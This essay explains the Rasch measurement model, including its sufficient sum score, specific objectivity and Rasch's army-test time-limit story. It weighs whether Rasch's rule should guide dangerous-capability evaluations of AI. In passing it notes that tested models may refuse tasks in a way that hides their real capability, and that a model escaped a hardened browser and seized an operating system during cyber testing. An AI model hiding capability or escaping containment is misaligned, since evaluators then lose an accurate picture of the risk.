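# Rasch's rule of changing the test rather than the model, and whether it should govern dangerous-capability evaluations

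## Tests, latent scales and dangerous-capability evaluations

The Rasch model is a statistical model of how people answer tests. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed it on intelligence tests in the 1950s and published it in 1960. Researchers in education, psychology and health still use it to turn right and wrong answers into a measurement of something they cannot observe directly, such as reading ability. The model is strict, and many tests do not fit it. When a test did not fit, Rasch suspected the test before the model, which was unusual for a statistician.

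The same choice now comes up in AI testing. Companies and governments give AI systems many tasks to find out whether the systems could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon. Adding up the results into one figure for how dangerous a system is would be convenient, but the total is meaningful only if the tasks measure the same thing. Rasch's model offers one way to check whether they do.

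### Items, test takers and latent scales

An *item* is one question or task in a test, scored here only as solved or not solved. The *test taker* is whoever or whatever answers the items, such as a child, an army recruit or an AI system. *Objective Comparisons* (Rasch, 1964) starts from a table with a row for each of 1,000 Danish army recruits, a column for each item of an intelligence test, and a right or wrong answer in every cell.

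The much smaller table below shows results for four invented AI systems. A 1 means the system solved the item, a 0 means it did not, and the *sum score* is the number of items it solved.

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Any system that solves an item here also solves every item to its left, so its row can be reconstructed from its sum score alone. A system that scored 2, for example, solved the two leftmost items and failed the other two. The obvious explanation is that the systems differ in one respect, ability, and that the items differ in how much of it they demand. Ability in this sense is a *latent scale*, an unobserved quantity that a tester infers from the answers. A test is *unidimensional* if one latent scale explains the pattern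 of answers, so that one number per test taker is enough.

Now suppose the tester replaces item 3 with a different task. Of the four systems, only the two that failed item 3 solve the new one.

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | New item 3 | Item 4 | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The column totals show nothing odd, since the four items still have four, three, two and one solvers. But the sum scores have changed a good deal. B has overtaken C and now ties with D, and a score of 2 can now come from solving items 1 and 2 or items 1 and 3.

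The table alone cannot show why the two weaker systems, A and B, solved a task that defeated the two stronger ones, C and D. The new item may call on a separate skill. A and B may have seen the answer in their training data. Or C and D may be able to solve the task but have refused because their developers trained them to turn down hazardous requests. Testers run into the last two problems often enough that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, tells them to remove leaked test material and to distinguish refusals from real limits of capability.

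Real answers are never as neat as the first table, and Rasch did not require them to be. In his model, the *odds* of solving an item depend only on the person's ability and the item's difficulty, so an able test taker will sometimes fail an easy item. Rasch mentions noise in the room, and people who find easy questions so irritating that they answer them wrongly more or less on purpose. *Issues in the Fit of Data to Psychometric Models*, an article on how to check test data against the model, gives an invented example in which 300 people of equal ability take a three-item test. Three of them solve only the hardest item, which is close to the 2.97 people expected under the model, even though the pattern looks absurd.

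*Misfit* is a departure of the observed answers from what the model predicts, and a single strange row seldom amounts to much of one. The thing to worry about, according to *Fits about "Misfit"*, is a highly probable event that keeps failing to happen. With four systems, the second table could be bad luck. If the same reversal held across four hundred systems it could not be, and the tester would have to do something about item 3. (Even the three odd people deserve a look, the article on fit argues, since it is fair to doubt whether the test measured the intended ability in them at all.)

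Whether a given test is unidimensional is therefore an empirical question. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch reports that a single ability value for each person described the answers to a set of number-sequence puzzles very well. The same approach failed for an "omnibus" intelligence test, whose items presumably drew on quite different mental functions. Dangerous-capability testing mixes biology questions, hacking tasks and programming jobs, so at first sight it looks more like the omnibus test.

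### Rasch's rule and the usual alternative

Under Rasch's rule, when the answers do not fit the model, the analyst looks for the fault first in the test, meaning the items or how they were administered. The analyst repairs the faulty part if possible, removes it if not, and leaves the model unchanged.

*Georg Rasch and Item Fit* (Kreiner, 2012) describes Rasch as an "absolute fundamentalist" about checking models against data. *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm* (Andrich, 2002) argues that his rule of changing the test rather than the model reverses the usual view of which is at fault, and that people with conventional training resist it for that reason. Rasch did not believe that the model was true, however. In his 1964 lectures he says that models "are never more than tentative" and that investigators should look for their weaknesses, which is slightly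 at odds with a rule under which investigators look for weaknesses in the test.

Most statisticians would do the opposite and change the model. *Issues in the Fit of Data to Psychometric Models* describes an extreme version of this attitude, in which the analyst treats the data as sacrosanct and adds parameters until the model fits. One common addition is a parameter for each item's *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of solving the item rises with ability. The Rasch model requires every item to have the same discrimination, whereas the *two-parameter model* lets it vary. With enough data like that in the second table, an analyst could even let the chance of solving item 3 *fall* as ability rises. The model would then fit, and it would fit equally well whether C and D lacked a skill or had refused. According to the article, most practitioners work somewhere between the two extremes.

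### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system could help cause severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that the system carries out on its own. The methods vary widely in cost and in how strong their evidence is. A benchmark of science questions is quick to run. Tests of a single skill that experts regard as the obstacle to real harm, such as competence in a wet laboratory, fall in the middle. At the expensive end, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the AI model and some without, and testers measure how much the access helps.

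The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, published an example on December 1, 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. In earlier simulations of this type, which AISI calls cyber ranges, experts had arranged vulnerabilities into a chain for the attacker to follow. Zero Energy's builders planted no vulnerabilities, so the AI model had to find and exploit one without help. AISI switched off the model's safeguards beforehand to learn what the model can do, rather than what it will do for a member of the public. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run that they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In the vocabulary above,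 Zero Energy is one very large item and the three models are the test takers.

Most evaluations have many smaller items, and then their order starts to matter. The AI security company Irregular gave two of the same models a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware, which it had sorted into tiers of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
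|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three tiers. These results are a good reason to check the order of difficulty rather than assume it, but they do not yet show misfit in Rasch's sense. The designers assigned the tiers, whereas Rasch estimates difficulty from the answers themselves, and a nine-point gap could be chance if each tier has only a handful of challenges.

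### What a capability threshold does with the result

Many AI developers have published safety policies that tie their actions to the results of these evaluations. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which such a policy requires new safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers twelve policies as of December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

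OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human involvement. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

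OpenAI went through the stages of that policy with GPT-6 Astra in under a month. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, it had concluded that the model did reach Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while staff strengthened the protections. OpenAI released the model on September 3 and described the new safeguards in its *Safety overview* (2026).

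The threshold in this case is a verbal description rather than a cut-off on a total score. OpenAI weighed automated benchmarks together with expert-led assessments in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The model scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so the company built a new set from 20 newer vulnerabilities. This resembles Rasch's practice of repairing the test. Other developers rely more on scores, and METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks.

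### Why people want one number

The most obvious reason is comparison. AISI reports that on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. The results are easy to compare partly because the steps form a sequence, so the count shows roughly how far into the network an attack got. A combined count of solved biology questions and hacking tasks cannot be interpreted this way.

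A single number also makes it possible to draw a trend. AISI estimates a "time horizon" for cyber tasks, which is the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this horizon, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A government can plan around a figure like that much more easily than around several hundred separate task results.

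Developers can also use scores to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common procedure in which a developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on, say, biology benchmarks, the developer may infer that it is safe enough too. This inference is sound for the first table above, where a lower score means fewer of the same abilities. In the second table, it could be seriously wrong. A scores lower than D, yet A solves item 3 and D does not. If item 3 is the dangerous one, the developer would wrongly clear A. A *risk score*, a single number meant to measure how much danger a system poses, has the same weakness if it is calculated from scores like these.

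### Discarding an item, a score or an evaluation

"Throw it out" is ambiguous advice when the results do not form a scale. The second table allows at least three readings of that advice.

The tester could discard the *item*. Without item 3, the scores become 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the remaining answers line up again, with B and C tied. But nobody would be able to tell from the new scores that A and B can do whatever item 3 required.

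The tester could instead discard the single score and keep every answer. The published result would then be the table, or perhaps a separate figure for each skill, with no claim that A, B, C and D stand in one order. The tester could still publish an *index*, a number that combines different things under a chosen rule without any claim that one latent quantity produced them. A price index combines bread prices and train fares in this way.

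Discarding the whole *evaluation* goes much further, because then none of the sixteen answers counts as evidence. That would be right if the grading software had been recording failed attacks as successes. But it would also discard D's success on item 4. If item 4 were a break-in to a network like Zero Energy, that success might be the most important thing the tester had learned, regardless of the results on the other items.

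## What a test gains when it fits the Rasch model

Throwing out an item loses information, so anyone who follows Rasch's rule needs a reason to want a test that fits the model. Rasch's reason was mathematical. If the answers fit the model, the sum score contains all the information in them about a test taker's ability, and a tester can compare the difficulty of two items without knowing how able the test takers were. Both properties can be proved in a few lines of algebra, and very few other models have them.

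### Ability times easiness

In his 1966 paper *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch builds the model from three assumptions. Each test taker has some probability of succeeding on each item. The odds of success are the test taker's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. Given the abilities and easinesses, the answers are independent of one another.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 2 mean two successes for every failure, or a probability of 2/3. With ξ (the Greek letter xi) for ability and e for easiness, the model is:

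odds of solving the item = ξ × e

P(solved) = ξe / (1 + ξe)

A test taker of ability 2 has odds of 2 on an item of easiness 1, and odds of 1, an even chance, on an item of easiness 0.5. The unit of ability is arbitrary, since doubling every ability and halving every easiness changes no prediction. Rasch fixes the unit by choosing one item as the standard and setting its easiness to 1, so an ability of 2 means odds of 2 on that item.

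Most later writers take logarithms. If θ is the logarithm of ability, and the difficulty b is the logarithm of easiness with its sign reversed, the same model becomes:

P(solved) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

In this logistic form, the logarithm of the odds is θ − b. Plotted against ability, the log-odds for each item form a straight line, and every line has the same slope, as Briggs shows in *The Rasch Model Paradigm*. The slope is the item's discrimination, which the model requires to be equal for all items.

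Rasch concedes that the multiplication rule may seem "rather bold, possibly even artificial". He could not check it directly, because he would have had to give one person the same item many times over, and people recognise questions they have seen before. (A tester can run an AI system on one item a hundred times with no memory of the earlier runs, so for AI the direct check is at least possible.)

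The independence assumption startled some psychologists, who knew that answers to different items usually correlate strongly. The assumption is compatible with those correlations. In *An Individual-Centered Approach to Item Analysis with Two Categories of Answers*, a 1964 draft of the same paper, Rasch imagines five people with abilities from 0.01 to 100. Their chances of solving an item of easiness 1 run from about 1% to 99%, and an item of easiness 10 from about 9% to 99.9%. The able people tend to solve both items and the weakest neither, so the answers correlate across the group, even though no individual's success on one item affects their chance on the other. The correlation vanishes among people of equal ability. A high correlation between two items may therefore show only that the group varied widely in ability.

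Some tests break the assumption. In The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described in the previous section, a system that gets stuck at step 12 presumably never gets a fair try at step 13. The step count is still useful, but a Rasch analysis could not treat the steps as 32 separate items.

### Comparing two items

Suppose a test taker attempts two items, with easiness e₁ and e₂. Independence allows the analyst to multiply the separate probabilities:

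P(solves only item 1) = ξe₁ / [(1 + ξe₁)(1 + ξe₂)]

P(solves only item 2) = ξe₂ / [(1 + ξe₁)(1 + ξe₂)]

The denominators are the same, and ability appears once in each numerator. Now set aside everyone who solved both items or neither. For those who remain, the chance that the solved item was item 1 is the first expression divided by the sum of the two, and ability cancels:

P(item 1, given exactly one solved) = e₁ / (e₁ + e₂)

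Here is the calculation for an item of easiness 1, an item of easiness 0.5, and test takers of ability 2 and 4.

| | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves item 1 (easiness 1) | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Solves item 2 (easiness 0.5) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Solves only item 1 | 1/3 | 4/15 |
| Solves only item 2 | 1/6 | 2/15 |
| Item 1, given exactly one solved | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The abler test taker does better on both items and is less likely to solve exactly one. When that does happen, the odds are still two to one that it was item 1. So if 300 people solve exactly one of the two items, and 200 of them solve item 1, the tester can estimate that item 1 is twice as easy as item 2 without knowing how able those people are.

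The result can also be used to check the model. Rasch suggests dividing the test takers into groups, by education or total score for example, and estimating the ratio separately in each. If the model holds, the estimates should differ only by chance. Suppose the second table of the previous section had a hundred copies of each system. All 200 weaker systems (the copies of A and B) solve the new item 3 and fail item 4, so item 3 looks far easier. Among the 200 stronger systems, only the copies of D solve exactly one of the two items, and they all solve item 4. Item 4 therefore looks easier in this group, and no single ratio fits both groups.

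Test takers and items can swap roles in this algebra. If exactly one of two test takers solves an item, the chance that it was the first is ξ₁ / (ξ₁ + ξ₂), whatever the item. Rasch found this useless in practice because his tests had only 17 or 18 items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI benchmarks often have thousands. Comparing two AI systems this way is therefore much more realistic than comparing two army recruits.

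### Why the sum score is enough

Take three items with easiness 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The probability of any pattern of answers is a fraction. Its denominator is the same for every pattern, and its numerator is the product of ability and easiness for each solved item. There are three ways to score 2:

| Items solved | Numerator | Share of those who score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ξ² × 0.5 | 4/7 |
| 1 and 3 | ξ² × 0.25 | 2/7 |
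| 2 and 3 | ξ² × 0.125 | 1/7 |

Each row has two solved items, so ability enters every row as ξ² and cancels out of the shares. A test taker who scores 2 has a 4/7 chance of having solved the two easiest items, whatever their ability. Once the tester knows the score, the pattern of solved items adds no information about ability. The sum score is then a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the data that keeps all the information about a parameter. Rasch credits the statistician R. A. Fisher with discovering in 1922 that such summaries exist.

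Someone who solved the two hardest items gets the same ability estimate as someone who solved the two easiest. This can look unfair, but the first person also failed the easiest item, and under the model that failure counts against them exactly as much as their success on the hardest item counts for them.

Turning a score into an ability estimate requires knowing how easy the items are. The analyst can estimate easiness first, without knowing the abilities, because ability cancels out of the shares in the table and leaves them dependent only on easiness. The analyst can then use the easiness estimates to estimate ability. This avoids what Rasch calls a vicious circle, in which each estimate would require the other.

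The pattern of answers is still useful for checking the model. If 40% of those who scored 2 had failed the easiest item, instead of the expected 14%, the tester would want to look at that item. Rasch extends the idea to the whole table of results. Under the model, all tables with the same row and column totals are equally probable, whatever the abilities and difficulties. Eight tables share the totals of the second table in the previous section. The observed one was as likely as any of the other seven, so the results from four systems alone give no grounds for rejecting the model.

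Another argument for fitting the model is accountability. *Ordering individuals with sum scores* (2016), which introduces a nonparametric version of the Rasch model, holds that anyone who judges people by their sum scores should reach the same conclusions as they would from those people's full sets of answers. A sufficient sum score guarantees this, though the article adds that the models with this guarantee are restrictive.

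### From a sufficient score back to the model

The converse argument shows how restrictive this is. Suppose that the sum score is sufficient and that the answers are independent given ability. Suppose also that two patterns of answers are identical except that the test taker solves only item 1 of the first two items in one pattern, and only item 2 in the other. Both patterns have the same sum score, so their relative probability cannot depend on ability. If it did, the pattern would provide information about ability that the score does not.

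By independence, that relative probability is the odds on item 1 divided by the odds on item 2. This ratio must therefore be the same for every test taker, as must the ratio for any other pair of items. If we choose one item as the standard and call each test taker's odds on it their ability, then their odds on any other item are that ability times a constant for that item, which is the Rasch model.

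A single latent scale, the odds on the standard item, follows from this argument without being assumed. So a developer who publishes only a total score and maintains that it omits nothing about the system's capability is making a very strong claim about the test. Truong and colleagues restate the theorem for AI benchmarks and use it to look for bad items.

Hessen (2005), in *Constant Latent Odds-Ratios Models and the Mantel-Haenszel Null Hypothesis*, credits the full version of the theorem to Fischer, who also assumed that the chance of success on every item rises continuously with ability from zero to one. Hessen shows that without those conditions, a few other models also have a sufficient sum score, including some in which even the weakest test takers have a fair chance of success. In all of them, the ratio of the odds of success on two items is still the same at every ability level, so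 the harder item is harder for everyone.

*Sufficient Statistics and Latent Trait Models* (Andersen, 1977) shows that no other summary can replace the sum score if the summary has to work whatever the properties of the items. If a minimal sufficient statistic of this kind exists (one with nothing superfluous in it), it is the sum score, and the items must have equal discriminations.

### Specific objectivity

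Rasch did not at first see how much the cancellation mattered. In *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), he recalls explaining a related model of reading speed to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch in 1959. Frisch listened politely until the reader's ability disappeared from a formula, and then said repeatedly how interesting that was. A few days later Rasch understood why, and began to ask which other models had the same property.

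These models make it possible to compare two test takers independently of the items used, and two items independently of the test takers. Rasch called this *specific objectivity*. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) also requires that the comparison not depend on which other test takers or items the tester included. He later wrote that without this requirement, it would be as if the heights of some books on a shelf could affect a comparison of the volumes of a glass and a bottle.

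Rasch's most ordinary example is dropping two ashtrays from six heights. The heavy one breaks only when dropped from the two greatest heights, and the light one breaks from all but the two lowest. The heavy ashtray is visibly stronger at the two middle heights, but at the other four both survive or both break. Rasch calls "stronger" a *local* comparison because whether it is true depends on the height. "At least as strong" is a *global* comparison because it holds at all six. Much like the highest and lowest drops, benchmarks on which every system scores close to 0% or 100% do little to show which system is more capable.

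The objectivity is called "specific" because the independence holds only within a stated frame of reference, meaning a particular class of test takers, a particular class of items and a particular kind of outcome. A set of hacking tasks that fits the model for last year's AI systems may not fit it for a system built differently, so the tester has to check again. Rasch adds that specific objectivity cannot protect an analysis from the statistician's choice of which deviations to look for, or from a psychologist whose attitudes have coloured the observations.

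Fitting the Rasch model also doesn't make a test good. The model requires items to have equal discrimination but not high discrimination, as Briggs points out, so a test can fit perfectly and still separate test takers poorly. A test can also fit without measuring a dangerous capability, as a set of harmless trivia questions could.

Rasch also made a stronger claim in *An Informal Report on the Present State of a Theory of Objectivity*, that when an item has only two possible outcomes, his model is both sufficient and necessary for specific objectivity. Tutz (2024) disagrees in *Invariance of comparisons*. The older normal-ogive model, which takes its curve from the normal distribution, typically fits about as well, and Tutz finds it hard to believe that only one of the two permits invariant comparisons. In any model where the probability of success depends only on ability minus difficulty,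 a suitable transformation of the probabilities makes ability cancel when two items are compared.

Testers see successes and failures rather than probabilities. The Rasch model avoids this problem with its sufficient sum score, and Tutz agrees that no curve except the logistic has one. He proposes an approximate estimator for the other curves. In a simulation where the Rasch model was true, the estimator's average error was 0.268, against 0.231 for the usual method based on sum scores. The case that the Rasch model is unique therefore depends on how much one insists on the sum score. The dispute otherwise matters little, because Tutz's alternatives also describe each item by its difficulty alone.

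### What unequal discrimination destroys

With a for an item's discrimination, the two-parameter model is:

P(solved) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

With a = 1 for every item, this is the Rasch model again. The table shows what happens when the discriminations differ.

| | Item 1 (discrimination 0.5, difficulty 0) | Item 2 (discrimination 2, difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ability 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
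| Success rate at ability 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Item 2 is much harder for the weaker test taker and easier for the stronger one. The two items' success-rate curves cross at an ability of about 1.33, so which item is harder depends on the test taker's ability.

The split between the items also stops being constant. Among test takers who solve exactly one of these items, 88% of those with ability 0 solve item 1, compared with 27% of those with ability 2. An estimate of the items' relative difficulty would therefore depend on how many strong and weak test takers were in the sample.

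Wright (1992), in *IRT in the 1990s*, illustrates the consequence with an invented vocabulary test on which a first-grader finds "red" easier than "drink" and a third-grader finds "drink" easier than "red". Wright objects that a ruler of this kind changes for every level of ability. In dangerous-capability evaluations, testers can safely skip the harder hacking tasks after a system fails the "easier" ones only if the order of difficulty is the same for every system.

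Comparisons between test takers have a different problem, which is that the size of the gap depends on the item. Going from ability 0 to ability 2 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on item 1 and about 55 on item 2, though the abler test taker does better on both.

The sum score, however, may even rank test takers in the wrong order. In the two-parameter model, as Hessen notes, the sufficient statistic is a weighted sum, in which each solved item counts in proportion to its discrimination. Suppose a test has three items of discrimination 0.5 and one of discrimination 2. One system solves only the first three, for a sum score of 3 and a weighted sum of 1.5. Another solves only the last, for a sum score of 1 and a weighted sum of 2. Under the model, the second system has the higher ability, whatever the items' difficulties, so if the model is right, ranking by sum score puts the two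 in the wrong order. The analyst usually has to estimate the weights from the answers, so adding new test takers can change the scores of earlier ones.

### Three causes of misfit

A failure to fit the Rasch model does not by itself identify the cause. Briggs, in *Evaluating IRT Model Fit*, lists a single latent scale, independent answers and a correctly shaped curve as separate assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold. Setting aside dependence between answers, a tester needs to distinguish three causes.

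The simplest cause of misfit is a faulty item. Its wording may be ambiguous, its answer key wrong, or its grading unreliable. If the key is wrong, test takers who know the right answer lose the point, so success may even become rarer as ability rises. The other items can still fit well, and the faulty one may fit too once someone corrects the key.

The second cause is unequal discrimination on one latent scale, as in the example above. This can happen when nothing is wrong with any item. The results don't fit the Rasch model, but the two-parameter model describes them correctly with one ability per test taker. They are therefore unidimensional, and a tester who concludes from the misfit that the items measure different things is mistaken.

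In the third case, the items really do measure different things. Imagine a test with ten biology items and ten hacking items, all of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1. One system has ability 2 in biology and 0 in hacking, and another has the reverse. Each should solve about 73% of the items in its strong subject and 27% in its weak one, so both have an expected total of 10 out of 20 despite their opposite strengths. Reweighting the items would not help, since neither system is ahead in both subjects. The Rasch model would fit each half of the test if it were scored separately.

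In 1961, Rasch wrote that if a check for a single dimension failed, the analyst should drop that assumption and try several dimensions. But he was discussing items with any number of possible responses. For items with only two, he concluded in a later report that specific objectivity allows just one ability per test taker. So a tester who scores items as solved or not solved, and wants to keep specific objectivity, has to split a test that fails the check.

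Checking whether the order of the items or of the test takers changes helps tell the three causes apart. With unequal discriminations, the items' order of difficulty changes from one test taker to another, but the test takers keep the same order on every item, apart from chance. With two latent scales, the test takers' order changes too, consistently across a whole group of items. A wrong answer key can also reverse the test takers' order, but only on the item concerned.

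In practice the categories overlap. An item may discriminate weakly because it partly measures something else, and Wright treats unequal discrimination in general as a sign of biased items or extra dimensions. That may often be true of real tests, but it isn't logically necessary, because the two-parameter model allows items to discriminate unequally on a single scale.

The new item 3 in the previous section reversed the order of the test takers. If that reversal is real, unequal discrimination cannot explain it, but a faulty item or a second latent scale could. To find out which, the tester would need more items of the same kind. If A and B beat C and D on those too, a bad answer key probably isn't the explanation.

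## What Rasch did when a test did not fit

In the 1950s, the psychologist Børge Prien was building an intelligence test for the Danish army. Only two of its four subtests fitted Rasch's model, although Prien had constructed all four with equal care. Rasch eventually traced the misfit in the other two to the time limits.

### The army test

Rasch had answers from 1,094 recruits to four kinds of problem. In the letter matrices, a recruit worked out which letters belonged in the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. In the number sequences, he continued a series of four numbers. The verbal analogies had the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and in the geometric problems he divided a figure into some or all of five given shapes. Guessing was not much help in any of them, because even the analogies had what Rasch called a practically infinite number of possible answers.

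The table shows how the subtests fared in his first analysis. The time limits are those of the final version, which dates from 1957.

| Subtest | Items | Minutes | Seconds per item | Fitted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 17 | 15 | 53 | Yes |
| Letter matrices | 19 | 15 | 47 | Yes |
| Geometric figures | 18 | 10 | 33 | No |
| Verbal analogies | 24 | 5 | 13 | No |

The geometric figures surprised Rasch. He had seen the same kind of misfit in the omnibus intelligence test mentioned earlier, but he thought nobody could expect one parameter per person to describe the answers to that test. That reason did not apply to the figures, because every item posed the same kind of task, just as in the number sequences.

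### Checking the slopes

Rasch liked to look at his data before he calculated anything. According to *Georg Rasch and Item Fit*, his principle, which rhymes in Danish, was to draw (*tegne*) before calculating (*regne*), and he had many students drawing plots for him. The obituary *Georg Rasch 1901-1980* says he often went through hundreds of simple tables and diagrams before he would accept that a model fitted.

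Rasch's 1964 lectures describe the check he used on the army test. He sorted the recruits by sum score. For each score group and each item, he divided the number who solved the item by the number who did not, and took the logarithm to get the log-odds. People with the same sum score probably have similar abilities, so he treated each group as if it had a single ability. Under the model, the log-odds for a group and an item should roughly equal the log of the group's ability plus the log of the item's easiness.

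Next he plotted each item's log-odds against the group's average over all the items. Moving to an abler group should raise the average and the single item by the same amount, so each item should give a straight line with a slope of 1. An easier item should have a higher line, but not a steeper one. Here are some invented log-odds for three score groups:

| Score group | Average of all items | Item P | Item Q | Item R |
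|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Middle | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The lines for items P and Q both rise by 1 whenever the average rises by 1, so both items pass. Q's line is 2 units above P's, which makes Q about 7.4 times as easy (the exponential of 2). Item R's line is also straight, but its slope is 0.5, so R discriminates less sharply than the others and fails the check.

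The method is approximate, since people with equal scores don't have exactly equal abilities. It also breaks down where everyone or no one in a group solves an item, because the log-odds are then infinite, and Rasch began by leaving those cases out. He called the items that passed "conformal" and said that in some sense they hang together. When constructing a test, he advised, one should choose closely related items, and not put arithmetic and analogies in the same test. (The army added up its recruits' scores on both.)

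The letter matrices and number sequences produced parallel lines with a slope of 1. The figures and analogies also produced straight lines, but with "all sorts of slopes".

Straight lines with different slopes are what the two-parameter model predicts, so an analyst who gave each item its own discrimination would probably have obtained a good fit and had little reason to look further. Rasch, however, wanted to know why two carefully made subtests had failed.

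### How the time limits spoiled two subtests

Prien had tried out the subtests on random samples of 200 recruits, with generous time limits. The scores on the letter matrices and number sequences were well spread out. The figures and analogies were far too easy, so too many recruits scored near the top.

The army needed the test in a month, which left no time to try out harder items. Prien, with Rasch advising him on the statistics, took what Rasch later called the easy way out and severely cut the time for the two easy subtests. In 1953, when this happened, Rasch had worked out only "the barest scraps of the theory". The scores spread out nicely, but Rasch later wrote that "we spoiled the test", because the two subtests now measured a mixture of ability and speed.

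A time limit can change the slopes because the items ran roughly from easy to hard, and any item a recruit never reached counted as unsolved. This can do a lot of harm when the limit is tight. It did little harm in the number sequences, since a separate experiment had shown that hardly anyone would have solved many more items with unlimited time.

Suppose equally able recruits each have a 60% chance of solving item 15 if they reach it. If only half of them reach it, their success rate on it drops to 30%, while their success rate on item 3, which they all reach, stays the same. Across all recruits, most of those with high sum scores reached item 15 and many of those with low sum scores did not, so success on item 15 climbs more steeply with the sum score than it otherwise would. The items then have different slopes even if none of them is flawed. A cap on running time could have the same effect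 on an AI benchmark.

To test his theory, Rasch went back to the old answers. He sorted the recruits by working speed, measured by the number of items completed, and repeated the graphical check within each group. He called the result "startling". The lines were parallel in every group, with a slope of 1, and the distances between them agreed across groups for items that more than one group had reached. An item that was twice as easy as another for slow workers was also twice as easy for fast ones.

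This is Rasch's own account. His 1966 paper mentions the reanalysis without giving the data, so readers cannot tell from it how large the speed groups were or how closely the lines agreed. Much of his later work is also hard to check because it was never published. In the posthumous collection *Rasch Lectures* (Rasch, 2001), the editors Lina Wolk Olsen and Svend Kreiner explain that most of his work on the models after 1961 exists only as typewritten notes.

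### The rule in Rasch's own words

Rasch told the story in his 1964 lectures and concluded, "It was not the model that failed". He said the test construction had failed, and that nobody should expect the model to work well with "sloppy test construction". Blaming the test reverses the usual practice of blaming the model, and Andrich traces this reversal to Rasch's 1960 book.

Rasch draws a milder moral in the 1966 paper. He warns that observers can easily make their observations in a way that destroys a specific objectivity they could have had. In his other example, an analyst merges a question's five answer categories into three for convenience. If the version of the model for several categories holds for the five, it is "mathematically almost impossible" for it to hold for the three as well, so any misfit the analyst then finds comes from merging the categories.

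Rasch concludes that researchers should look for a suitable model and see whether it works, but should also ask "how to make observations in such a way that specific objectivity obtains". In the 1964 draft he calls the two questions "equally relevant". This leaves room for choosing another model, so it falls short of a rule that the model must never change.

Some later adherents are stricter. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), a paper on developing a physics test, holds that misfit requires revising the test, not the model. Andrich, who worked with Rasch in Australia in 1974, recalls in *Some Insights into Objective Measurement* (1998) realising that the case for Rasch's models does not depend on whether they describe any particular data.

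Rasch told his 1964 audience that "models are never true and they are not meant to be so". He gave the example of the mathematical pendulum, a heavy point on a weightless string that swings without friction in a vacuum. No such pendulum exists, but the idea is still useful. A physicist whose real pendulum slows down faster than expected could add air resistance to the model or pump the air out of the chamber. Rasch's rule favors the second option, which changes the experiment rather than the model. This preference does not contradict his remark about models, because it does not require believing that any real pendulum is frictionless.

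The evidence for how Rasch treated single items is secondhand. Kreiner reports in *Georg Rasch and Item Fit* that Rasch wanted a misfitting item revised if at all possible, and otherwise removed. This included items that discriminate too strongly as well as too weakly, which may seem counterintuitive, since an item that sharply separates strong and weak test takers looks like a good one.

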